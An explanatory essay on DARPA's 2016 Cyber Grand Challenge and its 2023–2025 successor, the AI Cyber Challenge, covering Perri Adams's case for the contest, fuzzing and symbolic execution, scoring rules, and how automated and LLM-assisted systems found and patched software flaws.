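# Perri Adams on the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge as a precedent for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

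## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and what it showed

In August 2023 Perri Adams, then a program manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. Its nearest precedent is DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), which had the same core aim. The CGC ran from 2014 to 2016 and ended with seven machines attacking one another's software on a stage in Las Vegas.

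### Finding flaws by machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not, such as give away a password. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. In 2016 skilled people did most of the finding and patching by hand, which was slow. DARPA (2016) pointed out that the Heartbleed bug was in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds a vulnerability, proves that it is real and patches it without human help. The proof, called a proof of vulnerability (PoV) in CGC, is an input that triggers the flaw.

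Most of the systems in CGC relied on two techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which make it crash. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra. It follows the program's instructions, collects the condition at each branch, and passes those conditions to a solver, which finds an input that satisfies them all.

Suppose a program crashes only if a four-byte field in its input holds one specific value. Four bytes can hold 2³² values, so random guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or five days at 10,000 runs a second. Good fuzzers improve on random guessing by recording which parts of the code each input reaches and building on the inputs that reach new code. This doesn't help if the program compares all four bytes in one step, because a guess with three correct bytes reaches the same code as a guess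 with none. Symbolic execution extracts the condition from the comparison and solves for the value at once.

Symbolic execution struggles with large programs. Every yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths through a program, so 40 independent branches give 2⁴⁰ paths, about a trillion. Researchers call this growth path explosion, or state explosion. Following all those paths at 10,000 a second would take about three and a half years, and symbolic execution is much slower than that. A fuzzer copes better with a large program but stalls at the four-byte check. According to ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, practitioners of each method had tended to distrust the other, and several teams learned only through the contest that the two worked better together.

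### The contest

Mike Walker, the DARPA program manager who launched CGC in 2013, modelled it on capture the flag (CTF), a hacking contest in which teams attack and often defend prepared programs. The project had a $55 million budget, according to Communications of the ACM, and drew more than 100 teams.

A qualifying round in June 2015 cut the field to seven. Each CRS had 24 hours to work on 131 unfamiliar binaries, which are programs in the machine code that a computer runs, without the source code that people write. Every binary contained at least one planted vulnerability. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explained in *House Rules* how they designed the scoring to give zero to a system that attacked but defended nothing. Speed also mattered, and Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) reported in *Mechanical Phish* that one of the teams that crashed the most binaries failed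 to qualify because its patches performed poorly. Their own team, Shellphish, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, put its entry together in two and a half weeks. It qualified by crashing 42 of the binaries and preventing crashes in 49.

The final took place on 4 August 2016, alongside the hacker convention DEF CON. Each CRS ran on 64 DARPA-supplied servers behind an air gap, and a disc-changing robot was the only data link to the outside. Published accounts of the final's length range from eight hours to nearly twelve; the log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds over 9 hours 12 minutes.

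Instead of using Linux or Windows, DARPA wrote a small operating system for the event, DECREE, and commissioned new programs to run on it, so that no team could look up known flaws. Programs make requests to the operating system, known as system calls, and a symbolic executor needs a model of what each call does. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE had seven, which covered sending and receiving data, waiting, claiming and releasing memory, producing random numbers and stopping. It had no file storage. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of the team thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day.

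All seven systems started with identical copies of each program. In any round, a CRS could send PoVs against its rivals' copies and submit a patched replacement for its own. A crash alone no longer counted as a PoV. The input had to either crash the program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, to simulate taking control of it, or read four bytes from a secret region of memory, to simulate data theft. Rivals could download every patch and look for flaws in it.

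For each program in each round, the score was a product:

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the patched program failed functional tests or needed more than about 5% extra running time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival's PoV succeeded that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation, which rewarded attack, started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals that the system's own PoV succeeded against. A perfect round on one program scored 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. A system that did nothing scored 2 if no rival's PoV succeeded against its copy and 1 otherwise.

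Whenever a competitor replaced one of its programs, the organisers took that program out of service for one round, and its availability for that round was zero. A system with no working attack of its own lost 2 points by patching a program that nobody had yet broken, and saved 1 point for every later round in which a rival would otherwise have broken in. The patch improved its score only if rivals would have succeeded in more than two of those rounds. Mostly they would not have, since Price and colleagues reported that competitors proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs in the final.

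Some of those 20 were still impressive. Chris Eagle, one of the scoring designers, counted at least five in which the machines had found flaws that the programs' authors never intended. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quoted his message on a security mailing list. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, an old and well-understood type in which a program writes past the end of a reserved stretch of memory. But a machine also proved a much harder flaw, a version of the "crackaddr" bug from the mail program Sendmail, which researchers had recreated and studied because automatic tools could not find it.

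| Place | System and team | Points | Successful attacks | Program sets broken | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | $2 million |
| 2 | Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | $1 million |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | $750,000 |
| 4 | Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | none |
| 5 | Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | none |
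| 6 | Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | none |
| 7 | Crspy (disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | none |

Team Shellphish published the points and attack counts used here. Success at attacking had little to do with final placing. Galactica landed 392 successful attacks and Jima 22, but their scores were 1,097 points apart. Mechanical Phish attacked more successfully than any other system but lost that advantage by patching nearly every program, and the resulting downtime lost it about 17,000 points. Its makers estimated that it would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each program only after launching its own attack on it.

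By two estimates, an entry that did nothing would have finished third and won $750,000. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) puts its score at 258,500 points, based on DARPA's round-by-round data, and Team Shellphish put it at 255,678. Both scores are uncertain, since some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones. The final standings are therefore a poor measure of how well the machines could defend.

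### How Mayhem won

Mayhem began as a research tool at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes how the tool worked on raw binaries and backed every bug it reported with a working exploit. ForAllSecure, the company that grew out of the research, spent two years turning Mayhem into a cyber reasoning system (CRS).

Its chief executive described the method in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). Mayhem translated each binary into a form suited to analysis, then ran fuzzing and symbolic execution side by side and fed the results of each into the other. Fuzzing made 67% of the final discoveries and symbolic execution 33%, but these figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution, because the symbolic executor often got past a difficult check into a promising part of the code, where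 the fuzzer then found the bug. In the four-byte example, the symbolic executor would solve for the field once and the fuzzer would explore the code behind it. Mechanical Phish used a similar arrangement and limited path explosion by symbolically tracing only the paths its fuzzer had marked as interesting.

For defence, Mayhem prepared several candidate patches for each program. Some applied general hardening, which makes a program more difficult to exploit whether or not it has a known flaw. Others added safety checks at the location of a known bug. Mayhem generated test cases from the original binary and replayed them on each candidate to measure any loss of function or speed. If the best patch added more than 5% overhead, leaving the buggy original in place could be better.

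Mayhem had to decide when to deploy a patch. Team captain Alex Rebert told Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a ForAllSecure podcast, that the ideal would have been to see one round ahead. Mayhem relied on clues instead. If it found a bug within seconds of starting on a program, its rivals would probably find it too, which was a reason to patch. Reports of crashes in its own copy were another, though a crash did not prove that a rival had a working PoV. Mayhem also sent rivals inputs that caused crashes it could not exploit, to try to make them waste a round on patching. It patched only ten binaries all day.

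Mayhem broke down around the midpoint, landing its last successful attack in round 49. The team never established the cause, but its members suspected a growing backlog of data, which left the system submitting work for rounds that had already closed. They asked DARPA to reboot it, but Walker's staff refused because they could find no fault in the hardware or the contest's own systems and the rules allowed no human help. According to fuzyll's figures, Mayhem scored exactly what a do-nothing entry would have scored from round 71 to round 94. Even so, its lead shrank only from 10,000 points in round 60, as given in DARPA's broadcast, to 8,006 at the end. Rebert credited the win to a strong first half and to a scoring system under which being down was "a pretty good strategy".

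### Against human teams

The next day Mayhem became the first machine to enter the DEF CON CTF. Walker said that any finish other than last would be shocking. A student poster from Tufts University noted that the organisers had adopted CGC's format so that a machine could take part, which meant that the human teams were competing in a format designed for machines. The rules that LegitBS (2016) published penalised teams for patching and scored them on efficiency.

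Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team just above it scored 73,368, and the winner, PPP, scored 113,555. PPP was a Carnegie Mellon team that shared several members with ForAllSecure. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. Brumley, who ran ForAllSecure and mentored PPP, recalled a line of code that PPP's players suspected but could not exploit, because they would have had to track an extremely complicated program state. Mayhem produced the exploit in a fraction of a second. Brumley thought it lacked the intuition to know where to look and the ability to invent a kind of attack that nobody had programmed into it.

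### Full autonomy, on small programs

On the night of the final, Walker called the result "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible", in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which "didn't go very far". The claim holds for autonomy. Seven systems analysed unfamiliar programs for nine hours, and together they found flaws, proved them and fielded replacement programs without human help.

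There is less evidence on the quality of the repairs. In the qualifier, the organisers tested every patch against their own PoVs. In the final, they relied on the competitors' attacks. No competitor produced a successful attack on 62 of the program sets, so the final did not test whether patches to those sets could stop one. Price and colleagues conceded that keeping their own PoVs in the final might have demonstrated patching better.

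The small size of the programs was also a problem, because for many of them one extra page of memory could push the availability score to zero. To give teams room to add code, the organisers padded every binary with a PDF file and a routine that processed it, neither of which the program needed. Teams realised that their systems could remove the padding and use the freed memory for general hardening. The organisers had wanted patches that corrected the particular flaw, but their scoring could not enforce this on such small programs.

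Before the contest, Mayhem's makers had run it on 37,391 real programs from the Linux distribution Debian, for about five minutes each, and found 13,875 new bugs, by Brumley's count. That run searched for bugs and exploits but did not involve deploying patches or keeping a service running. CGC did not test the full cycle on a browser or a web server, with hundreds of system calls, years of accumulated code and no guarantee that there was a flaw to find. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who had built the third-placed system, compared CGC to DARPA's first contest for self-driving vehicles, which was held in the desert. They said their system would struggle on real-world software about as much as those prototype vehicles would have in a city.

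## How Adams made the case for a second contest

Seven years passed between the CGC final and DARPA's next contest for cyber reasoning systems, which Perri Adams created. According to her DARPA staff biography, *Perri Adams*, she had played CTF for years and helped to organise the DEF CON CTF, which Mayhem had entered in 2016. She studied computer science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and worked at Boeing and Two Six Technologies before joining DARPA.

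Adams was first a technical adviser at DARPA, then a program manager in its Information Innovation Office. By August 2024 she had become special assistant to the director, and Andrew Carney was running AIxCC. She has since left the agency. Her speaker page for the NDSS Symposium, a security conference, is titled *Perri Adams, Dartmouth College ISTS Fellow* and also lists her as an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins University.

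### The announcement and its argument

Adams announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Jeff Moss, the conference's founder, gave her the floor during his opening speech. According to Infosecurity Magazine, DARPA offered $18.5 million in prizes, including $4 million for the winner, twice what Mayhem had won. It set aside another $7 million for small businesses that wanted to compete. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would give competitors access to their AI technology.

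The day before, Adams had taken part in a White House press call. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, said on the call that the White House had asked DARPA to take on AI for cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *The White House's 'AI Cyber Challenge' aims to crowdsource national security solutions*. Prabhakar was DARPA's director during the 2016 contest, and a photograph published by DARPA shows her on stage with Mayhem's makers at the closing ceremony.

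Adams's remarks over the two days fit into an argument with four steps:

1. Attackers work at a scale that defenders cannot match with the tools they have.
2. The methods of 2016 did not close that gap.
3. Recent AI might help to close it.
4. AI is not enough by itself, so DARPA should bring the right people together in a contest.

Adams stated every step except the one about 2016.

Adams told the Black Hat audience that defenders had to protect critical infrastructure but "can't do it at the scale it's being attacked". On the press call, she said that hackers were exploiting the lack of suitable tools. DARPA (2023) connected the problem to open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often write. It cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, the layers of programs that run everything from phones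 to electrical grids. A flaw in one popular project can therefore affect many systems. Neither Adams nor DARPA quantified the gap between attack and defence.

CGC never tried the full cycle on large real programs, so it did not measure the gap or show that the methods failed there. ForAllSecure's run on Debian had found thousands of new bugs, which suggests that finding bugs was only part of the problem, since someone still had to fix them.

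Adams said there was "no silver bullet" in the race between offence and defence, but called AI "a very promising approach" to keeping defence ahead. According to SC Media's *DARPA sponsors competition for AI innovation and cybersecurity* (2023), she also said in the speech, "AI is not enough. We need a force multiplier". By a force multiplier she meant something that would bring top thinkers together in one room, which was her reason for holding a contest.

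Much of this was the government's shared position. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, had told reporters the day before that there was "no magic one shot" and that AI could help keep defence one step ahead, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The similar phrasing suggests that officials had prepared the message together. The speech therefore shows the official case for AIxCC better than it shows how Adams herself weighed the lessons of 2016.

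### What Adams said about CGC

The published accounts of the launch contain no direct statement by Adams about the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA's announcement quoted her twice but didn't mention the earlier contest, and the reporters who covered Black Hat and the press call quoted nothing from her about it. Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity* (2023) mentions DARPA's previous challenge to build automatic defences, but the reporter supplied that background.

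Adams also discussed AIxCC in three podcast episodes: Security Conversations' *DARPA's Perri Adams on CTF hacking, new $20M AI Cyber Challenge* (2023), DARPA's *The AI Cyber Challenge* (2023) and CyberScoop's *Perri Adams on DARPA’s AI cyber challenge and Israeli cyber operations*. On 11 August 2023 she moderated a recorded DEF CON panel, *DARPA Announces an AI Cyber Initiative*, with representatives of the four AI companies. DARPA advertised its episode as covering the backstory of AIxCC, where CGC would be a natural subject. None of the four published descriptions mentions CGC, but they are only organisers' summaries and so are weak evidence of whether she discussed it.

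Her closest quoted remark came at the AIxCC semifinal in August 2024, when she said that AI "could be a revolutionary add-on to existing program analysis methods", according to CyberScoop's *DARPA competition shows promise of using AI to find and patch bugs*. Program analysis covers techniques for working out what a program can do, including the fuzzing and symbolic execution that CGC's systems used. Adams was thus treating the methods of 2016 as something to build on, whether or not she had the contest in mind. In the same article, the reporter, not Adams, describes CGC as a predecessor of AIxCC.

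People outside DARPA also linked the two contests. Trail of Bits (2024), a security firm that entered both, called CGC the "spiritual predecessor" of AIxCC. *SoK* (2026), a study of AIxCC, called it CGC's "spiritual successor" because it kept the central idea of fully autonomous systems.

### The driverless-vehicle precedent

DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, cited a different precedent, telling reporters that AIxCC followed the model of the Grand Challenge, DARPA's desert race for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first race, in 2004, but five completed the course the next year. McHenry said that DARPA wanted to "again create this kind of new ecosystem", with a varied set of competitors supported by leading AI companies.

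DARPA's outreach office gave Fox News nearly the same sentence, then listed the results of earlier contests. LIDAR, which measures distance with laser light, "emerged in force" after the vehicle races. A robotics contest produced a research robot and open-source software, and one held underground encouraged better simulation tools. The office credited CGC with helping visualisation and with "advanced cyber reasoning systems now in commercial use". DARPA thus named CGC during the launch as one of several contests with useful results. It did not present AIxCC as a continuation of CGC's technical work.

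The choice of precedent affects what would count as success for AIxCC. CGC provides a technical baseline, so the new systems should be able to handle larger and more realistic software than Mayhem and its rivals did, and AI should account for some of the improvement. If AIxCC is instead a way to build a field, as the vehicle races were, the scores matter less than who enters, what they learn and whether they keep working on the problem afterwards. The 2004 race did well by that standard even though it went badly on the day.

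Several of DARPA's choices in 2023 suited the second purpose. The agency paid small businesses to take part so that the richest teams would not dominate. It also encouraged winners to publish their code. McHenry expected the focus on open-source software to spread the benefits widely and told reporters that "a rising tide lifts all boats", according to FedScoop's *White House launches AI cyber challenge*.

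The two precedents are compatible, however. Shellphish's members had already compared CGC to the desert race and real-world software to a city. In that comparison, AIxCC is the attempt to drive in the city. CGC had also helped build a field of competitors. Shellphish and Trail of Bits, two of the seven AIxCC finalists, had both competed in CGC. In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Tyler Nighswander of Theori, another finalist, recalled being on the team that won CGC.

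### What language models might add

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text and code, and it can read and write both. At the launch, Adams was quoted using a broader phrase, "AI-enabled capabilities", for what had been developed over the past decade. But the four companies working with DARPA all made LLMs, and DARPA said in *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) that the companies would give eligible teams credits to use them. IAPP's *US launches AI Cyber Challenge to secure critical digital infrastructures* (2023), citing the news site Nextgov, quoted Neuberger as saying that teams "will now have the power of modern" AI. Her "now" suggests a contrast with earlier efforts, though she named none in that remark.

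CGC's systems worked on machine code, which retains little of the programmers' intent. Source code contains names, comments and familiar patterns that show what each part is for. Carney said in 2024 that this semantic information often overwhelms developers and that AI could help experts concentrate on program analysis. He described the idea behind AIxCC as combining LLMs with program analysis and the skills of security researchers, according to The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition*.

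A database program shows how the combination might work. Its queries must follow a strict grammar, so a fuzzer that changes characters at random mostly produces queries that the program rejects, and it rarely tests the code that runs them. A symbolic executor could in principle solve for a valid query, but the grammar-checking code branches at almost every character, which creates too many paths to explore. An LLM trained on many such queries can write valid ones, including unusual ones, for the fuzzer to start from. An LLM can also read a function that copies a user's text into a fixed amount of memory, see that nothing checks the text's length, and draft the missing check.

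An LLM may also report a flaw that does not exist. Older tools can check the report by running the program on the proposed input. If the program crashes, the crash is real even if the LLM's explanation of it is wrong. AIxCC kept CGC's requirement for a PoV, which CyberScoop described as a guard against such false reports.

Many specialists doubted that LLMs would add much. Kathleen Fisher, director of the office where Adams had created AIxCC, recalled in DARPA's 2025 podcast that people in the field were "pretty skeptical" at the start. She said they expected traditional program analysis to win and changed their minds during the competition.

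### A contest that could fail

If the sceptics had been right, a team relying mainly on the methods of 2016 might have won AIxCC, which would have counted against the idea behind the contest. Adams did not promise that AIxCC would succeed. Both in DARPA's announcement and on the press call, she described the benefits it would bring if it did. At the 2024 semifinal, Carney acknowledged that DARPA had not known at launch whether its hypothesis would be proven (DARPA, 2024).

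The episode notes for Security Conversations' *Perri Adams on Proof Engines, LLMs, and the New Era* (2026) use the phrase "allowed to fail" as the heading for one part of an interview with Adams. The part just before it covers whether AIxCC had been a hard sell inside DARPA. The wording is the programme's, and the notes contain no quotes from Adams on either subject.

DARPA's outreach office had explained the general principle in 2023. When DARPA awards a grant or contract, it chooses a recipient it hopes will succeed. With a prize, DARPA sets a goal and does not have to predict who will reach it or how, which leaves room for approaches that might otherwise seem too risky.

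A prize does not remove all the risk. DARPA promised money to the top-scoring teams, so it could have ended up rewarding the best of a weak field. It also would have learned little about whether LLMs helped if AIxCC had used scoring like CGC's, under which a team could place high by doing nothing.

### Adams's doubts and the halting problem

In August 2024, the month of the semifinal, Adams gave a keynote at WOOT, a workshop for research on attacking computer systems. In *AI and White Hat Hacking* (2024), she set out two possibilities. AI might be a "panacea" that transforms static analysis (examining code without running it) and produces working exploits on demand. Or it might help only with "well-constrained subproblems" and bring smaller but still worthwhile gains. She thought it was too soon to tell which. Her description of AI as an add-on to program analysis fits either outcome, since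 an LLM that only wrote better starting inputs for a fuzzer would also be an add-on.

Adams returned to the question in 2025 in a keynote at OffensiveCon, an offensive security conference. In *Automating Your Job?*, she wrote that it would take years to fully understand how AI would affect vulnerability discovery, but that people had begun to learn what models do well and where they struggle. She thought AI developers needed security practitioners to help them find out, partly because there were still no good ways to measure such specialised skills. She also pointed to two "fundamental realities of computer science", the halting problem and state explosion.

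The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this correctly in every case. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program stops, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, and no program can be correct in every case.

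The same limit applies to finding vulnerabilities. For any program P, one can write a second program that simulates P and, if the simulation ends, carries out a flawed instruction. An attacker can trigger that flaw only if P stops, so a tool that could always tell whether a program has a flaw an attacker can trigger would solve the halting problem. No such tool can exist, whether it uses fuzzing, symbolic execution or an LLM.

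Adams told reporters in 2023 that the aim was to "automatically defend any kind of software from attack", but this limit is a reason not to take that too literally. No tool can be right about every possible program, though one can still be right about many of the programs that people actually write. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Software Engineering Daily, the host credited a guest with building a tool that automatically proves whether certain types of programs stop. Defenders can also avoid the problem by adding a length check to a piece of code without first establishing that an attacker could reach it, and the general hardening in CGC worked this way.

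State explosion, which had limited symbolic execution in CGC, is the more practical obstacle. An LLM cannot reduce the number of paths through a program, but it might make better guesses about which few are worth following. Brumley had thought Mayhem lacked this sense of where to look.

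## What AIxCC changed and what its results showed

Andrew Carney ran AIxCC after Adams and presented its results in August 2025. The contest kept CGC's central rule, that no human could help the machines during a scored round, but differed from CGC in most other ways.

| | CGC final, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the software | Binaries | Source code in C and Java |
| Origin of the software | Small programs written for the contest | Real open-source projects, most with planted flaws |
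| Task | Attack rivals and defend against them | Find and fix flaws |
| What a PoV had to do | Simulate a takeover or a data theft | Trigger a crash or another detectable fault |
| Tools | Entrants' own | Entrants' own, plus LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Publication of entries | Not required | Required |

The larger programs tested whether the full cycle of finding, proving and patching flaws would work on software that people use. *SoK*, a 2026 study led by Cen Zhang of Georgia Tech, reports that the projects scored in the final ranged from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million for Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. The organisers wrote most of the flaws because a real flaw and its fix might have been in an LLM's training data. Carney said on DARPA's podcast that no person or LLM had seen the planted flaws before.

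AIxCC gave each finalist $50,000 of LLM credits and $85,000 of cloud computing for the final, so every team could find out what LLMs could add. It also dropped CGC's attacks on rivals, which shifted the test towards repair. One team's PoV could still cause another's patch to fail, because the organisers ran every team's PoVs against each patch. They also reviewed patches by hand, which CGC's scoring had not involved.

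When DARPA launched AIxCC, it only encouraged winners to publish their code. By the semifinal, teams had to release their code as open source to take prize money or enter the final (Openwall, 2024). In *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) described the change from CGC as a move from laboratory demonstrations to deployable tools.

The scoring rewarded work that would save a developer time. A PoV earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and late submissions earned as little as half. A system could earn up to 1 point by judging whether a warning from another tool described a real flaw. It could earn up to 7 more by correctly linking its findings about the same flaw in a "bundle", or lose up to 7 for a wrong link. The organisers then multiplied the total for each project by an accuracy factor:

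1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. The factor is 0.9999 when r is 90%, 0.94 when it is 50% and 0.87 when it is 40%, so a few mistakes barely lower the score, but many lower it much more. A system that submitted nothing scored zero, whereas in 2016 it might have come third.

### One flaw through Atlantis

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built Atlantis, the winning system. During the 2024 semifinal, Atlantis found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. SQLite is one of the world's most widely used database programs. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains the flaw and the patch.

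SQLite can index text by splitting it into overlapping runs of three characters. Users can adjust the index with options, each a name followed by a value, such as "case_sensitive 1". The code steps through the list of options two entries at a time, treating the first as a name and the second as its value, but it did not check that the second entry existed. This command triggers the flaw:

```
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
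```

The list has only one entry. The code reads a second one anyway, finds zero where it expects a memory address, and crashes.

To search for such inputs, a fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes each input to one part of the project. Random changes are very unlikely to produce this command, which must name the right kind of index and give a real option without its value. The version of Atlantis in the 2025 final used LLMs to work out the expected input format from the harness, list useful words for the fuzzer to insert, and write short programs that generate inputs. Some of its LLM agents also tried to write the triggering input directly. Team Atlanta did not say which part of the 2024 version produced the SQLite command.

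LLMs can also help symbolic execution. Taesoo Kim, who led the team, gave an example on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). The web server Nginx compares some strings by their hashes, numbers computed from the strings in a way that is very hard to reverse, so a solver gets stuck. An LLM can recognise the hash function, and the symbolic executor can then treat it as returning the string unchanged, which leaves the solver an ordinary comparison.

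When an input causes a crash, Atlantis runs it again in a copy of the organisers' test environment and discards it if it duplicates an earlier find. Otherwise, Atlantis submits it as a PoV and passes it to LLM agents that write patches. Atlantis checks each patch by rebuilding the program, rerunning the PoV and running the project's own tests. The patch for SQLite checked that a value existed before reading it, and returned an error if it did not. Building, patching and checking took about 15 minutes in this case.

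A bad patch can pass checks like these. Team Atlanta gave the same crash to the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt, and the model's patch stopped the crash but still let the code read past the end of the list. Atlantis also had a patch rejected in the semifinal. That patch prevented a crash and passed the public tests but failed the organisers' private ones, according to an August 2024 post by Team Atlanta.

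### The semifinal and the final

Forty-two teams entered AIxCC, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 with $2 million each. In the final, in the summer of 2025, the systems had about 143 hours to analyse 53 challenge projects, 48 of which counted towards the score. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August.

| All teams together | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
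| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws in the final, with 77% found and 61% patched. Carney showed those figures on slides at DEF CON in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and they still circulate. The contest's administrator later recounted the planted flaws and corrected the total to 63. An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected percentages. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) put the 77% found straight after the number of patches, which makes it look like the share patched. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of those found.

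Better systems explain only part of the improvement between the two rounds. Carney told OpenSSF that the semifinal teams had only a few hundred dollars of computing in total. They also had to prove a flaw themselves before earning points for patching it. The organisers dropped this rule for the final because it held back systems that were good at patching flaws but weak at finding them. In Team Atlanta's view, no system had worked properly on the Linux kernel, one of the semifinal's five projects.

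DARPA counted 18 real flaws in the final and 11 patches for them. *SoK* later counted 25 real flaws across ten projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA's average cost of about $152 per completed task counts each successful PoV, patch, judgement on a warning, or bundle as a task, so fixing one flaw could involve several. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched, although much of that paid for different teams to do the same work. At $152 each, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes, but *SoK* lists only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. DARPA's average must therefore either include duplicates or leave out some of the spending.

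### Why Team Atlanta won

| Team | Score | Correct PoVs | Correct patches | Spent on LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $1,100 |
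| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $600 |

The scores and spending come from *SoK*, as do the submission totals and accuracy rates used for the other columns. Members of Team Atlanta led the study, with co-authors from two other finalists and the company that organised the contest, so it is not an outside assessment. But they had the contest's own records, and they reported Atlantis's failures as well as those of the other systems.

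They concluded that reliability accounted for most of the gap in scores. Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably made Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stall partway through. Lacrosse's main machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta, but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

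Team Atlanta wrote that its system, Atlantis, failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. Hours before the entry deadline, the team had also found a line of code that stopped Atlantis from patching any file with "fuzz" in its path. The organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names, so that line could have disabled patching altogether. The team fixed it and later learned that no project in the final had such a name.

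Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because of accuracy. Theori led by about 227 points to 220 before the accuracy factor was applied, but then lost 16 points. It had been willing to submit patches for flaws it had not proved. In *AIxCC finals*, written before the results, Trail of Bits understood the limit to be two such patches for every patch of a proven flaw. Three of Theori's patches for unproven flaws were correct, but bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges brought its patch accuracy down to 32%.

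*SoK* estimates that a system using only basic techniques could have reached the top three if it had run reliably throughout. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which team used LLMs best.

### What fuzzing could do alone

All seven finalists used LLMs, and nobody has rerun their systems without them. The closest comparison is an experiment in *SoK*. After the contest, the researchers ran ordinary fuzzing without LLMs for up to six hours on each harness that could reach the planted flaws, and repeated it three times. The fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws.

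Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. The finalists together found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Some required a valid PDF or spreadsheet as input. Others lay behind a check on compressed or encoded text, and an LLM could work out how to pass the check by reading the code.

Fifteen of those 22 were in challenges where the system received a recent change to the code and had to determine whether it had introduced a flaw. Two teams had also built fuzzers that steer towards a chosen place in the code, an older way to use such a hint, but these found no flaws of this kind that teams without them had missed. *SoK* credits the LLMs' reasoning instead. Neither the finalists nor the fuzzing experiment found the remaining seven flaws. Two of them required the system to carry out several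 steps of encryption or similar scrambling exactly, and the LLMs made errors.

The results of 42-b3yond-6ug limit how much of the flaw discovery can be credited to LLMs. The team found flaws through fuzzing and conventional program analysis, using LLMs only in supporting roles such as writing starting inputs. It spent $1,100 on LLMs overall, yet submitted 41 correct PoVs, more than any team except Team Atlanta. The contest's design also made fuzzing easier, because the organisers supplied the harnesses for every scored project.

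### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

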